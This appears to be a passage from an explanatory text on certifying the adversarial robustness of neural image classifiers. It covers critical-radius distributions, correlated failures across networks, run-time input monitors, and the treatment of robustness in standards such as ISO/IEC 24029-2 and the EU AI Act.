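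In the two-neuron network with k = 1.9, the inputs (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.5, 0) have critical radii of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45. The network is robust at all three for ε = 0.4, at two for ε = 0.5 and at one for ε = 0.8. The critical radii give the certified accuracy at every ε, so nobody has to choose ε in advance.

For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical radii fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. If m is the median and σ the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of images that are robust at radius ε is

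1 − Φ((ln ε − ln m) / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With m = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, for example, 92% of images are robust at ε = 0.01 and 8% at ε = 0.04. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images, which suggests that the distribution carries over to new images from the same source.

A fitted curve is least reliable for the most fragile images, which matter most for safety. In the example, only about one image in 360 has a critical radius below 0.005, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. Most of the adversarially trained networks also did not follow the log-normal shape, and on some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks complete verification took too long to give precise distributions.

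An image's fragility seems to depend partly on the image itself, not only on the network. Critical radii correlated strongly between networks on training images, though less so on test images. *CTBENCH* reports a similar pattern for certified networks. At ε = 0.1, six MNIST networks all failed to get a certificate on the same 93 images, whereas Mao and colleagues calculate that almost no images would have defeated all six if the failures were independent. A developer can examine such images to find out what makes them hard. But a second certified network is a weaker backup than its own score suggests, because it tends to fail on the same images as the first.

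### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A run-time monitor checks each image before the system acts on its label. It could measure brightness and camera movement and raise an alarm if either leaves the verified range, or use a measure such as surprise to detect images unlike the training data. A Lipschitz network can also compute a certified radius for each image it receives. If the image is an altered copy of some original and the alteration is smaller than that radius, the network gives the original the same label.

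Monitors also make mistakes, and if unusual images are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose 1% of images come from unverified conditions, and a monitor detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary images. Among 10,000 images, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and misses 10 images from unverified conditions. That may be acceptable if an alarm makes the system slow down or ask a person, but not if it stops a vehicle. Monitors of this kind cannot check whether the correct label is the same throughout a perturbation set, so people still have to judge that when they choose the set.

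### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards usually define robustness much more broadly than verifiers do. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, that defines robustness as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No perturbation set used in verification can cover all circumstances. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to differences between development data and data in use. A certificate for an ℓ∞ ball mainly addresses robustness to attacks.

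The international standard closest to this subject is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, which explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. Under the standard, a proof therefore counts as evidence for the property it covers. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2022 draft also relates robustness to a domain, the set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. The standard does not set a minimum radius or certified accuracy for all classifiers.

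The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how proofs from formal methods could contribute to the evidence for approving a machine-learning system, and reported their findings in 2023. Their case study was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, so they did not test whether the approach works for image classifiers.

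Coverage is established in aviation only for conventional software, where guidance calls for MC/DC in the most critical programs. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report that gives non-binding guidance on testing AI systems, describes neuron-based criteria such as neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It does not mention formal verification or coverage. A developer could offer either as part of the evidence, but neither is compulsory or enough by itself. In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that the field still needed standardised certification processes and widely accepted benchmarks.
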